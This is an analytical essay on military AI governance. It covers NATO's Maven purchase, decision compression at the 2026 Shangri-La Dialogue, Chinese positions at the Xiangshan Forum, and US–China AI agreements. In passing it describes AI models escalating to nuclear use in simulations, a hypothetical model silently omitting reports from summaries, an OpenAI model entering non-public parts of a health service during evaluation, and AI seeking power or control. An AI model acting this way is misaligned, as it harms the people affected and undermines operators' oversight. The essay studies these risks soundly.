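Since the summit, officials have treated the pledge as a reason to move faster. Dylan Browne, the head of the NCIA, cited it in November 2026 when he urged NATO to adopt technology faster to be ready before a conflict began, according to EconoTimes' *NATO Agency Chief Urges Faster Military Technology Adoption* (2026). NATO does not appear to have published any evaluation of a frontier model for misaligned behaviour.

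### The argument over speed

Supporters of fast adoption have a good practical argument. Noah Sylvia of RUSI, a British defence think tank, called the six-month purchase of Maven "insane by defence standards" in RUSI's *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025). Sylvia said software usually takes years to buy, certify and deploy, and is typically out of date by then. A certified system can still be unsafe if it is obsolete, particularly if an enemy is using a newer model to attack it. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, told Politico that allies can have every capability their adversaries have, provided they move first.

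US Army Colonel Arnel David, who directs the NATO task force introducing Maven, told Forces News that the generals and admirals understand the need for AI. He sees the obstacle as a "frozen middle" of officers of his own rank who would rather stick with PowerPoint. "That thinking is dangerous," he said, because NATO has to change "if we want to win on a future battlefield". He is surely right that some of these officers are just set in their ways. But a colonel who distrusts a summary because nobody can explain how the system produced it is applying NATO's own principle of explainability, and efforts to overcome resistance to AI may not distinguish between the two.

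*Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the Estonian think tank ICDS, argues that competition with China has led the United States to cast aside many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy. Europeans had assumed that the weapons they bought from America would keep following the shared principles. ICDS now sees a cultural gap between Washington, which puts speed first and rejects regulatory constraints, and Europeans, who ask how to use AI safely, transparently and accountably. This contrast is a little too flattering to Europe, because the same brief urges European allies to speed up their own use of military AI and build advanced models without the United States. European officials also spent June asking for faster access to the most powerful models available.

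Kunertova's warning is more useful because it concerns what could go wrong inside a headquarters. AI could shorten the time for decisions and flood commanders with poor data. Complex systems could also have accidents that are hard to tell apart from enemy interference. In one of the study's scenarios, political and military leaders believe the hype about AI, overestimate its early benefits and race for "phantom" advantages that make the world less stable.

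On its website, NATO says that AI is introducing "new risks and vulnerabilities". Kunertova disagrees, arguing that the vulnerabilities are not fundamentally different from existing cyber risks, though their consequences may be greater. This is persuasive for stolen models, poisoned training data and jammed sensors, which all involve an attacker. Kunertova was studying how adversaries might counter NATO's AI, so the risks identified were likely to be of this kind. But a misaligned model can cause harm without an attacker. If Maven began to leave awkward reports out of its summaries because of how its model was trained, investigators trained in cyber security might spend weeks looking for a Russian intruder.

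NATO can use its exercises to find out how serious these problems are, at little extra cost. The Joint Warfare Centre is already building Maven into the exercises it directs, and David's task force took part in NATO's first AI wargaming experiment of its kind, in Oxford in November 2026. Organisers could secretly remove important reports from the summaries and measure how long staff take to notice. They could also switch Maven off halfway through an exercise and see whether the headquarters can still do its job.

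## The Shangri-La Dialogue and the fear of decisions made too fast

NATO bought Maven partly because it lets a headquarters work faster. At the Shangri-La Dialogue in Singapore on 30 May 2026, a Pakistani general who commands rocket forces argued that this kind of speed could push leaders into extreme decisions. Some press reports then wrongly presented AI as the main fear at the summit.

### AI at the Dialogue before 2026

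The Dialogue first held a special session on AI and cyberwarfare in 2018, according to Shephard's *US needs to become proactive on AI and cyber threats*. Special sessions are smaller than the plenaries where ministers give speeches, and leave more room for discussion.

At the 2023 session on technological competition, Singapore's cyber defence chief, Brigadier-General Edward Chen, warned that generative AI allowed even non-state actors to threaten a society with deepfakes. Avril Haines, then the US director of national intelligence, said AI was developing and spreading so fast that partners had to cooperate on it. Lithuania's vice-minister of defence, Žilvinas Tomkus, called AI an "enabler" in war rather than a solution, and said that cyber and technological warfare was not the top priority for the Baltic states, which had to prepare for a full-scale attack (IISS, 2023).

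A 2024 session had AI in its title, and its speakers had different worries. General Timothy Haugh, the head of US Cyber Command, contrasted America's responsible use of AI with other countries' use of it to control their societies. Lieutenant General Ahsan Gulrez of Pakistan was concerned about small states, non-state actors and technology companies gaining access to AI. Admiral Rob Bauer, who chaired NATO's Military Committee, reminded the audience that modern war still involved trenches and artillery. China's defence minister, Dong Jun, objected in his own plenary to "technology blockades", presumably meaning American limits on chip exports.

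Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), came closest to the worry expressed in 2026. She said AI was influencing the choice of targets in ways that exceeded human cognitive capacity, and asked states to agree a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. The IISS summary, which gives each speaker only a paragraph, contains no warning that an AI system might act against its own operators.

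In 2025 the defence ministers of New Zealand, France and Finland called for new rules on cyberspace, outer space and undersea infrastructure, according to The Star's *Cyber, space, sea threats require new rules, more cooperation* (2025). The discussion of undersea infrastructure led to an agreement a year later.

### The 2026 panel on strategic stability

The panel on 30 May 2026 about "managing threats to strategic stability" kept returning to AI. Strategic stability usually means that no nuclear power sees an advantage in striking first, so panels on it tend to be about missiles and arms control.

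Lieutenant General Nauman Zakria, who commands the Pakistani army's rocket force and one of its corps, said that AI could speed up a conflict until "a human can't evaluate the situation fast enough". As a result, he said, "people will act irrationally, and the actions will be extreme." He spoke a year after Pakistan's brief war with India, in which he was involved.

General Onno Eichelsheim, the Dutch chief of defence, agreed that AI was "a huge risk in escalation". But he said he was not naive and that armed forces would use it anyway, as the Ukrainians already did to anticipate Russian attacks. Bloomberg's *At summit, AI dangers dwarf nuclear concerns* reports no proposal from him for reducing the risk.

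Spoljaric was concerned more about responsibility than speed. "We don't know where the trigger is pulled," she said, adding that it could be thousands of kilometres away. The ICRC works in about 90 conflicts, and she said that not knowing where the decision makers were had made it harder to keep aid workers and civilians safe, according to Mothership's *No more 'freeloading', China's delegation, war in an AI age* (2026).

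China's speaker was Major General Meng Xiangqing, a professor at its National Defense University, who led the army's delegation of experts. China's defence minister stayed away for the second year running. Meng restated China's policy of never using nuclear weapons first. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that he also promoted a treaty in which the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) would promise not to use nuclear weapons first against one another. In CCTV+'s *Singapore-Shangri-La Dialogue/Stability/Chinese Expert* (2026), he adds that China still supports eventually eliminating nuclear arms.

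Meng said that the United States and Israel had used AI to select more than a thousand targets in the first days of their war with Iran. He argued that AI might make armed forces more effective but could also take the war in an uncontrolled direction. According to *Major powers urged to guard strategic stability* (Jiang, 2026), a report for the state-owned China Daily, he warned that algorithms with power over life and death could lead to "technological loss of control".

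Meng used that phrase to describe what might happen if people handed such decisions to machines, although it sounds like a warning about misalignment. His remedy was to keep war and weapons under human control. He supported a binding agreement on military AI, but China would accept one only "when conditions are ripe". A Chinese position paper on the subject does not mention restricting lethal autonomous weapons, according to The Next Web's *AI eclipsed nuclear weapons as the dominant threat*.

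### Decision compression, stage by stage

Zakria explained his fear with the OODA loop, a model of combat developed by the American fighter pilot John Boyd. Commanders observe what is happening, orient themselves by working out what it means, decide what to do, and act. Their action changes the situation, and the cycle starts again. Boyd's theory gives every army a reason to speed up. He argued that the side that went through the cycle faster would usually win, because its opponent would keep responding to a situation that no longer existed.

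AI can shorten each stage. Software can watch thousands of sensors at once, match what they detect to known threats, suggest responses and pass on orders.

In an invented example, two neighbouring countries have moved troops to their border, and a radar in one of them shows missiles flying towards that country's launch sites. The alarm is false, caused by a fault in the radar's software. A second radar without the fault will be able to scan the same area 15 minutes later.

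| Stage | What happens | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Staff collect reports from radars and satellites | 8 | 1 |
| Orient | Analysts work out what the reports mean | 10 | 2 |
| Decide | The commander consults others and chooses a response | 7 | 4 |
| Act | Orders reach the launchers, which fire | 5 | 1 |
| Total | | 30 | 8 |

Without AI, the analysts are still discussing the alarm when the second radar shows an empty sky, so they cancel it. With AI, the country fires its missiles seven minutes before that radar reading arrives.

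The commander's time to think has fallen only from seven minutes to four. Most of the lost time came from observing and orienting, which used to take 18 minutes and now take three. People spent those 18 minutes on routine work such as making phone calls and comparing printouts, which also gave them time to notice mistakes before anyone had to decide.

Faster analysis does not have to shorten the time left for a decision. If the commander could still wait 30 minutes, AI would leave 26 of them for the decision, almost four times as many as before. The commander fires after eight minutes because the other country has AI too and might destroy the launchers within ten. Decision compression therefore depends heavily on how fast each side thinks the other can act, so it is hard for one country to solve alone.

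The AI in this example has no aims of its own and relays the radar's report accurately, so the example illustrates the risk of escalation. But shortening the time for a decision would also make misalignment harder to catch, because in the 15 minutes saved on observing and orienting, an analyst might have noticed that a model was leaving out evidence or exaggerating a threat. No speaker made this connection in the published reports of the panel.

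Meng's nuclear proposal would relieve some of the pressure to decide quickly, although the reports do not show him linking it to AI. A government that has really ruled out using nuclear weapons first can wait until one has exploded, so a false alarm alone should not start a nuclear war. But nobody can verify a promise about what a leader will do in a crisis. Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, gave the same forum a reason for doubt when he said, according to SBS News, that China was expanding its nuclear forces partly to match or overtake the United States. The treaty would also leave out India and Pakistan, whose missiles could reach each other's territory within minutes.

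### Evidence for and against the fear

The panel's examples show that armed forces use AI to work faster, but not that they make worse decisions as a result. The Pentagon has confirmed that "advanced AI tools" helped it sift data and choose targets more quickly in its campaign against Iran, in which it has struck more than 13,000 targets. Neither Zakria nor the other speakers quoted in press reports named a strike that a slower process would have prevented. The Next Web says AI could leave leaders with seconds to decide instead of minutes or hours, but gives no case of this happening.

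A case from before the age of AI gives better evidence that a pause can prevent a disaster. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm because he reasoned that a real attack would involve many more. He was right, as sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warning. The case supports Zakria, since software acting on the warning alone might have passed it straight to the leadership. But it also counts slightly against him, because Petrov made a sensible decision with only minutes to think.

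Researchers have also tested how language models behave in simulated crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models in separate simulations. In each simulation, one model governed eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 kinds of action that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

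Kenneth Payne of King's College London (2026) set newer models against each other in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive in games with a known deadline.

The effect of the deadline is the finding most relevant to decision compression, but the deadline limited a model's turns in a game rather than a person's time to think. In both experiments, models made the decisions and no human commander could overrule them, so the results cannot show whether people decide worse when a fast model advises them. The models also had only the information provided in the game, and may have treated nuclear war as part of a story. The results are a good reason not to let a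 language model run a crisis, but none of the officers in Singapore proposed doing so. Testing Zakria's claim would require experienced officers to handle the same false alarm with and without AI, and with different amounts of time.

Other considerations make the fear less alarming. AI is adding to an old problem, since long-range missiles had cut the warning of a nuclear attack to about half an hour decades before anyone used AI for targeting. AI could also help to solve it, because software that compares many sensors quickly might expose a faulty radar before its false warning reaches the commander. Governments can gain time in other ways too. A country with missiles on submarines that an enemy cannot find has much less reason to fire within eight minutes. On balance the mechanism is sound, but nobody on the panel quantified how much AI has increased the danger.

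### How one panel became the whole summit

Bloomberg reported in its first sentence that AI had eclipsed nuclear weapons in one discussion at the forum, and added that nuclear weapons "still featured heavily" even there. The headline, "At summit, AI dangers dwarf nuclear concerns", was broader. The Next Web went further, calling AI the dominant threat at the summit and treating the panel as a sign of what the world's defence establishments now consider most pressing, though one session is limited evidence for that.

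Reporters who covered the rest of the meeting described different priorities. According to DW's *Shangri-La conference* (2026), rivalry between the United States and China dominated the talks, and the main response to it was rearmament. Military spending in the Asia-Pacific rose by 8.1 percent in 2025, to $681 billion. Ma and Hiciano (2026) also found, in *Shangri-La Dialogue Ends Amid Growing Concerns Over China*, that much of the forum was about China's military expansion. SBS News's main conclusion was that alarm over China's military and nuclear ambitions was growing.

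Journalists from Mothership, a Singaporean news site, watched the keynote, all six plenaries and two of the three special sessions, and reported that AI still came up in almost every one. The head of Malaysia's National Security Council, Nushirwan bin Zainal Abidin, compared AI to telecommunications around 2000, when countries used different standards that eventually converged. He thought AI standards should obviously converge too, but did not expect it soon because humans "are stupid in that way".

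These accounts are compatible, since ministers can mention AI in nearly every session and still fear China more. Much of the talk was probably about how AI would change the wars they were already preparing for.

### Hegseth on hard power and Chan on regulation

The US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, did not mention AI in his prepared speech, although US forces had given the panel one of its main examples. He asked allies to spend 3.5 percent of national income on defence and said that the United States planned to spend $1.5 trillion. He argued that allies needed combat power, not more conferences, and so called for "less Shangri-La, more ships, more subs". Ho (2026), in *The Shangri-La Dialogue at 23*, expected people to remember the meeting mainly for Hegseth's appeal.

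Hegseth did address escalation in a more traditional way. In *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at the 2026 Shangri-La Dialogue* (Hegseth, 2026), he said that American officers were meeting their Chinese counterparts more often and that open lines between the two militaries would "reduce the risk of miscalculation". A call to the other side could have exposed the false alarm in the invented example, but only if someone had answered within a few minutes and been believed. Such a line would therefore need trained staff at both ends day and night.

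The next day, Singapore's defence minister, Chan Chun Sing, described the problem of governing new technology more directly. In what he called the "Regulation Paradox", governments that regulate too early may stifle innovation, while those that wait too long may find that norms have become entrenched. Chan (2026), in *Speech by Minister for Defence, Mr Chan Chun Sing*, also said that no government wants "an uncontrollable AI-enabled weapons system". He did not say whether he meant a weapon that resists its operators or one that malfunctions.

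The paradox fairly describes the choice, but for decision compression, regulating too late would do more harm than regulating too early. A rule that no country may launch a strike on the basis of a single AI system's output would barely slow innovation if governments adopted it early. If they wait until each side expects the other to react within eight minutes, any country that slows down will feel exposed. Chan's argument therefore supports early rules on decision compression more strongly than early rules on AI in general.

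Tan, who defended the Dialogue against Hegseth, thinks its agenda is too broad for specialised technical problems. He prefers meetings such as the Digital Defence Symposium in Singapore, where armed forces can discuss acceptable behaviour in more detail. His own institute helps to organise the symposium, but he is right that a forum that also covers subjects as varied as Myanmar and submarines can give AI only a few hours.

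### The agreement on undersea infrastructure

Countries at the Dialogue can agree when the subject suits them. On 30 May, 17 countries launched the Guiding Principles for Underwater Infrastructure Defence Exchanges (GUIDE), which cover the protection of cables and pipelines and suggest areas for cooperation. They are not legally binding. *Create new norms & sustain practical cooperation to face emerging challenges* (de Souza, 2026) lists Singapore, Australia, France, Britain and Qatar among the 17, but not the United States, China, Russia, India or Japan.

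Small Wars Journal traces GUIDE to the previous year's Dialogue, but Singapore, Brunei and Thailand had also sponsored a paper on the subject for Southeast Asia's defence ministers in 2025. Officials had already begun the work elsewhere, and the Dialogue was a good place to gather signatures for it.

Hegseth, who wanted fewer such meetings, also benefited from the conference. He and the Australian and British defence ministers announced a joint project to develop uncrewed undersea vehicles to protect cables. Dobell (2026) wrote in *At sea amid ships, cables & drones* that the announcements "were all at sea". The forum produced no agreement on military AI.

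Cables were an easier subject for agreement than AI because ministers could point to actual damage. Taiwan reported five cases in 2025 alone, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Hegseth Applauds Allies, Prods China at Shangri-La Dialogue*, and Marles told the audience that Australia depends on just 15 cables. There is no similar list of crises that AI has made worse, so governments would have to act on a danger they have not yet seen.

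Chan said the purpose of GUIDE was to develop common practices before a crisis tests them, and the same approach could work for AI. A group of countries could agree to require confirmation from a second, independent sensor before acting on an AI warning, and practise this together. But only two of GUIDE's members, France and Britain, have nuclear weapons. A similar group on AI could establish good habits among friendly countries but might not reassure any of them about how quickly a rival would fire. Speakers at the Xiangshan Forum in Beijing have given similar warnings about speed, so the rivals may at least recognise the problem.

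### Sponsors that sell military AI

Companies that sell AI to armed forces help pay for the Dialogue. The sponsors in 2023 included Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. In 2024 they included Amazon Web Services, Google, Oracle, Palantir and the drone maker Anduril. Google's regional office also helped fund the programme for young leaders, who question ministers at the plenaries. Palantir sponsored the forum again in 2025, and the German military AI company Helsing sponsored it in 2026, according to Mothership.

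These companies support other defence events. Helsing was a gold sponsor of the 2025 RUSI Land Warfare Conference, and RUSI's *Conference sponsors* lists it beside the arms maker BAE Systems. Palantir sponsored an AI exhibition in the United States, as did Accenture Federal Services, which spoke of "a new era of competitiveness" in SCSP's *Palantir, Accenture Federal Services, American Security Fund, Windsurf, and Arm Partner*.

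Helsing and Palantir have a clear commercial interest. Helsing says that its software improves "combat functions and decision-making", and Palantir's Maven appeals to NATO because it is fast. A company with such products has more reason to want ministers to discuss how quickly to adopt AI than whether a slower process might be safer.

There is little sign that sponsorship changed what people said in 2026. Zakria, Eichelsheim and Spoljaric criticised the effects of military AI in a year when Helsing was a sponsor, and IISS states that it alone decides which activities it conducts. Older industries also paid for higher sponsorship tiers. The lead sponsors in 2024 were Airbus, BAE Systems, Boeing, Lockheed Martin, RTX and Saab, while Palantir was in the second tier and Anduril in the third. China's military growth and the war with Iran are enough to explain why ministers talked about rearmament,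 the main theme of the 2026 forum, although it also greatly benefits those companies.

Sponsorship could still have a less visible effect by giving companies access to the people who buy their products. IISS invites business leaders as delegates, and much of the forum's work happens in private. None of the four speakers whom reporters quoted from the strategic stability panel builds AI systems. Engineers from Palantir or Helsing could have told the audience how often their software raises a false alarm and how long users typically take to notice.

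## The Xiangshan Forum and US–China talks on AI and nuclear weapons

China's defence minister, Dong Jun, did not go to Singapore in 2026, but on 16 September he spoke at China's own defence conference, the Xiangshan Forum in Beijing. He called for more dialogue as rivalry over AI and outer space grows, according to CNA's *Greater dialogue as AI, outer space rivalries grow* (2026).

Chu (2026) reported for Reuters, in *AI military risks spark concern at China security conference*, that about 2,000 officers, diplomats and academics from 100 countries attended the forum. They included a senior Pentagon official, Russian academics, Taliban delegates and a North Korean representative. Feng and Shen (2026), in *Global delegates gather for Beijing Xiangshan Forum*, listed four plenary and eight parallel sessions. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, discussed US–China relations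 with the American researcher David Finkelstein.

Thailand's defence minister, Adul Boonthumjaroen, said that competition among the major powers was becoming more pronounced, and that building an international order was more urgent than settling "who will be the most powerful". Pakistan's defence secretary, Muhammad Ali, said that technology was "compressing the strategic timeline". He feared that AI would rush decisions and that disinformation would destroy public trust before governments could respond. A Pakistani general had given a similar warning about speed in Singapore in May. Pakistani officials have good reason to keep raising the subject, because missiles from a nuclear-armed neighbour could reach their country within minutes.

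Jürg Lauber, vice-president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, asked states to preserve human judgement and control over the use of force. Delegates from Bangladesh, Malaysia and Laos also expressed concern about AI. None of the speakers Chu quotes warned that an AI system might act against the people running it.

### Chinese officers on losing control

Chinese military writers came a little closer to that warning. On the eve of the forum, Xie Siqiang of the army's Academy of Military Sciences wrote in the army's newspaper that biased data could magnify strategic misjudgements and that out-of-control autonomous systems could escalate a conflict. His article, *Guiding AI towards Good, Building a Security Barrier Together* (Xie, 2026), also cited two foreign speakers from earlier forums. Gilles Carbonnier of the Red Cross had asked for binding international rules to stop lethal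 autonomous weapons from escaping effective human control. Lampros Stergioulas, who holds a UNESCO chair in AI, had compared the threat from military AI to that from nuclear weapons.

Xie concluded that participants in earlier years basically agreed that military AI must stay under human control and international rules. As a writer at the academy behind the forum, Xie has an interest in finding a consensus that matches Beijing's position. However, the Red Cross has asked for similar rules elsewhere, including in Singapore.

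Shang Shimin, another researcher at the same academy, made the clearest remark about control at the 2026 forum. He said that humans were unwittingly giving up control of technology, according to China Military Online's *Facing Risks and Challenges, Seeking Solutions* (2026). This describes passive loss of control. The reporter gives only that sentence, so it isn't clear whether Shang meant weapons, staff software or AI in general. Other experts at the sessions mentioned AI "hallucinations", false output that a model presents as fact, which could mislead commanders.

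Guo Xiaobing, who directs an arms control centre at a Chinese state think tank, said rules for AI were hard to write because the technology changes quickly, has both civilian and military uses, and involves many more actors than nuclear weapons do. As a result, rules lag behind and inspection is difficult, whereas nuclear arms control has treaties and established ways of checking compliance.

But the army's reporter also complained that certain countries were using their technological lead to seek "absolute military hegemony". Chinese officials, like American speakers, describe AI as a competition. They think China is behind and fear what the United States will do with its lead, whereas the American concern is that China will overtake them.

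### China's written position since 2021

China set out its position on military AI in December 2021, in a paper for a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It asked states, especially major powers, to develop military AI prudently and responsibly and not to seek absolute military advantage. It also said that weapons should remain under human control and that people should be able to halt them at any time. China wanted governments to work out international rules through dialogue, with wide participation. The paper did not propose banning any weapon or specify how much human involvement counts as control.

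China was more specific in a working paper for the same convention in 2022, which divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It gave the unacceptable kind five characteristics:

- It is lethal.
- It operates without human intervention throughout its task.
- Nobody can terminate it once it has started.
- It kills indiscriminately.
- It can "evolve", which means that it learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

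The third and fifth characteristics describe loss of control better than anything in the American declaration of 2023 or in NATO's principles. However, the paper appears to count a weapon as unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics, which would rule out very few weapons. A drone that chooses its own human targets would be acceptable if it had an off switch. No army is likely to want a weapon that nobody can stop and that kills at random, so China would give up almost nothing by renouncing it.

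Chinese civilian bodies have written about the danger more directly. In October 2023 Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, which said that AI must always remain under human control. On 1 November, the day after that year's Xiangshan Forum ended, China joined the Bletchley declaration, which warned of "unintended issues of control". China's representative in Britain was a vice-minister of science and technology. In September 2024 China's national cybersecurity standards committee published a safety framework that said AI might acquire resources, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans.

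By 2026 Xi himself was using similar language. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, he asked governments to take seriously the risks that arise within AI itself and from its use, and to set up systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response (Wang and Yang, 2026, *Xi Jinping Attends the Opening of the 2026 World AI Conference*). He also said that as AI develops faster, measures to prevent loss of control must improve in time (quoted in Wang, Yao and Gong, 2026, *Empowering Every Industry, Opening a New Chapter*).

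Xi did not describe how AI might escape control. Alongside these warnings, in his most safety-minded speech, he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, according to Xinhuanet's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). This was probably a complaint about American limits on chip exports.

Rivalry between ministries may explain why the strongest warnings come from civilians. *AI's Impact on China's Security Strategy and Asian Regional Security* (Seow, 2026) describes a Singapore workshop where the scholar Zhang Qiaochu argued that China is not a single coherent actor on AI. The defence ministry sees the United States as a threat and shows little support for strong regulation. The foreign ministry wants China to look like a responsible power. The internet regulator favours tighter rules, mainly because it fears that deepfakes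 and misinformation could weaken the Communist Party's ideological control.

Zhang also said that China at first supported legally binding commitments on AI but now prefers flexible ones, because binding rules could hold back its armed forces while it competes with the United States. This is consistent with China's record at the REAIM summits, where it has signed nothing since 2023. Major General Meng Xiangqing said in Singapore that a binding treaty must wait until the time is "ripe", and Zhang's account suggests that this may not happen for years.

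This account has limits, because Xi heads the armed forces as well as the party, and the army's website carried his Shanghai speech. He could order the defence ministry to treat loss of control as a military problem, but there is no public sign that he has.

### What the Chinese army is building

China does not publish its spending on military AI. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology used public purchasing records from 2020 to estimate that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly as much as the American armed forces. The estimate leaves out secret purchases and predates the boom in large language models, so it is probably well below what the PLA spends now.

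At the Singapore workshop, Yang Zi of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies gave a better idea of what the money is for. He said the PLA had studied the war in Ukraine closely and was unimpressed by Russia's outdated command systems. He thinks it is concentrating on AI that helps crewed and uncrewed vehicles fight together, on electronic warfare, and on logistics such as drone deliveries. It has experimented with drone swarms, which could find targets or jam an enemy's signals. It also wants advanced command systems that allow faster decisions.

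Dennis Wilder of Georgetown University expected the PLA to use AI to automate hacking, make deepfakes and analyse intelligence, but he offered no evidence that any of these systems exist. He was more worried about the people who would use them. Xi has removed many senior officers, including two top generals in January 2026, and Wilder warned that if Xi values loyalty over competence, officers may slip into groupthink and stop questioning intelligence. Human control is of little use if officers are afraid to disagree, particularly when the AI's assessment is the one their leader wants to hear.

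The PLA is buying AI for its speed while Chinese speakers at Xiangshan warn against letting machines decide too much. This is not quite hypocrisy, since China has never promised to stop developing military AI, and NATO bought Maven for similar reasons. Jinghan Zeng of City University of Hong Kong attributed the pattern to a security dilemma, in which each side's attempts to protect itself frighten the other. American breakthroughs alarm Beijing, which speeds up its own work, and China's progress then alarms Washington, which tightens its restrictions. Zeng traced Chinese anxiety about military AI partly to 2014, when the Obama administration announced a strategy to preserve America's technological lead. On his account, Chinese calls for restraint could be sincere and still have no effect on what the PLA buys.

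### The statement on nuclear weapons in 2024

The two governments made their first shared commitment on military AI on 16 November 2024, when President Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima during a summit of Pacific economies. The two leaders affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed that countries should develop military AI in a prudent and responsible manner, a phrase that China had used in its 2021 paper.

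The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar commitment about their own nuclear weapons in 2022. Biden and Xi agreed to begin government talks on AI at a meeting in California in November 2023, and officials held one round in Geneva in May 2024. That month an American official publicly urged China and Russia to make the same commitment as the Western powers. In September China declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint on military AI, which contained a sentence on nuclear weapons, but two months later Xi accepted a narrower statement from Biden.

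The Seoul signatories wanted human control of every action critical to decisions about nuclear use, including actions that inform those decisions, whereas the two presidents in Lima mentioned only the decision itself.

| | Seoul, September 2024 | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who agreed | 61 states, including the United States but not China | Biden and Xi | Trump and Xi, according to the US treasury secretary |
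| What it covers | Every action critical to informing and carrying out nuclear decisions | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Military decisions that use AI |
| What humans must do | Keep control and stay involved | Keep control | Be involved |

### What the nuclear statement leaves out

Suppose a president receives an AI model's assessment, based on radar and satellite data, that a nuclear attack is 97 percent certain. A second model then lists three possible responses, all of them nuclear, and the president chooses one. The government has kept the promise it made in Lima because a person made the decision, even though software supplied both the assessment and the options.

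The Lima statement therefore does not limit AI in early warning or in advice to commanders, where decision compression would do most of its damage, or in conventional attacks that might threaten the other side's nuclear missiles. Early warning is becoming more important to China in particular. The Pentagon says the PLA is moving towards a posture that would let it fire back on warning of an attack, before any missile has landed.

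The statement also does not address misalignment, since a president who follows a misaligned model's advice still has formal control of the decision.

Verification would be very difficult. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they cannot show what software runs in a command bunker. A government could show inspectors one version of a program and install another the next day. It would also be reluctant to let them in, because knowing how its nuclear command works would help an enemy disable it. Even with complete access, inspectors could confirm that a launch needs an order from a person, but not whether that person had questioned the machine's advice.

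The statement still has some value because it publicly commits both governments against the simplest and most frightening option, a computer that can launch nuclear weapons by itself. Officials on each side can quote it against colleagues who propose something close to that. Xi probably gave up very little by agreeing to it, since the leader of a party that guards its control of the armed forces so closely was unlikely to give a machine authority over its most dangerous weapons. This makes the promise more believable but less of an achievement. Neither government has since shown much wish to go further, and neither supported the 2025 UN resolution on AI and nuclear weapons.

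In November 2026, former senior American officials met Chinese counterparts in Beijing to discuss how to reduce the risk of accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), the American group that led the delegation. Governments can make some progress on this without inspecting each other. Each could look for weaknesses in its own warning systems and tell the other what kinds of safeguard it had added, without revealing how they work.

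### The Washington summit in September 2026

Donald Trump and Xi met twice in 2026 before they agreed on anything specific about AI. Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May, and Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits that meeting with a more pragmatic approach to AI. Xi made a state visit to Washington in late September, the same month that Anthropic and OpenAI said they would slow their AI development. In his opening remarks, he said the two countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control".

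The talks produced two new arrangements on AI, which the White House announced in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). One is a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. The other is a channel for the governments to contact each other about AI incidents. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), which reported no major breakthroughs.

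The two governments described the dialogue in different words. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". The next day, China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. Trump uses his term as a new name for all AI, so the American title is not evidence that the two sides planned to discuss superintelligence in the usual sense, a system far beyond human abilities.

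The channel could matter more than the dialogue. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the channel would let either government quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. That wording covers models that act on their own as well as models misused by criminals, so it comes closer to addressing loss of control than anything the two powers had agreed before. But the fact sheet did not define an incident, as Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

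An incident in June 2026 shows why the definition matters. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's personal records. If the service had been Chinese, Beijing might have taken the intrusion for American espionage. A prompt call could have prevented that if Washington had known about the incident, thought it serious enough to report, and been believed. Christopher LaRoche, whom EconoTimes quotes from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, similarly argues that without shared criteria for reporting and responding to incidents, one side could misread a technical fault as an attack.

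Optimists can point out that the channel serves both countries' interests, because a model that escaped control would threaten both, no matter who had built it. The experts at Munich in February had also asked for such channels. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought cooperation could begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though distrust might hinder this.

Sceptics point to the two governments' incentives. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News, in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), that both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Trump had said that month, "Whoever wins with AI wins." His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, supported the dialogue but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance".

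The sceptics are probably right about limits on development, which neither leader offered. Their argument applies less well to a telephone line, because a government can report an incident without slowing its research. The harder problem, as with the channels proposed at Munich, is getting a government to admit a domestic failure to a rival. Practice might help, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to establish a habit of talking before they have to rely on it.

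### Shenzhen and the promise of human involvement

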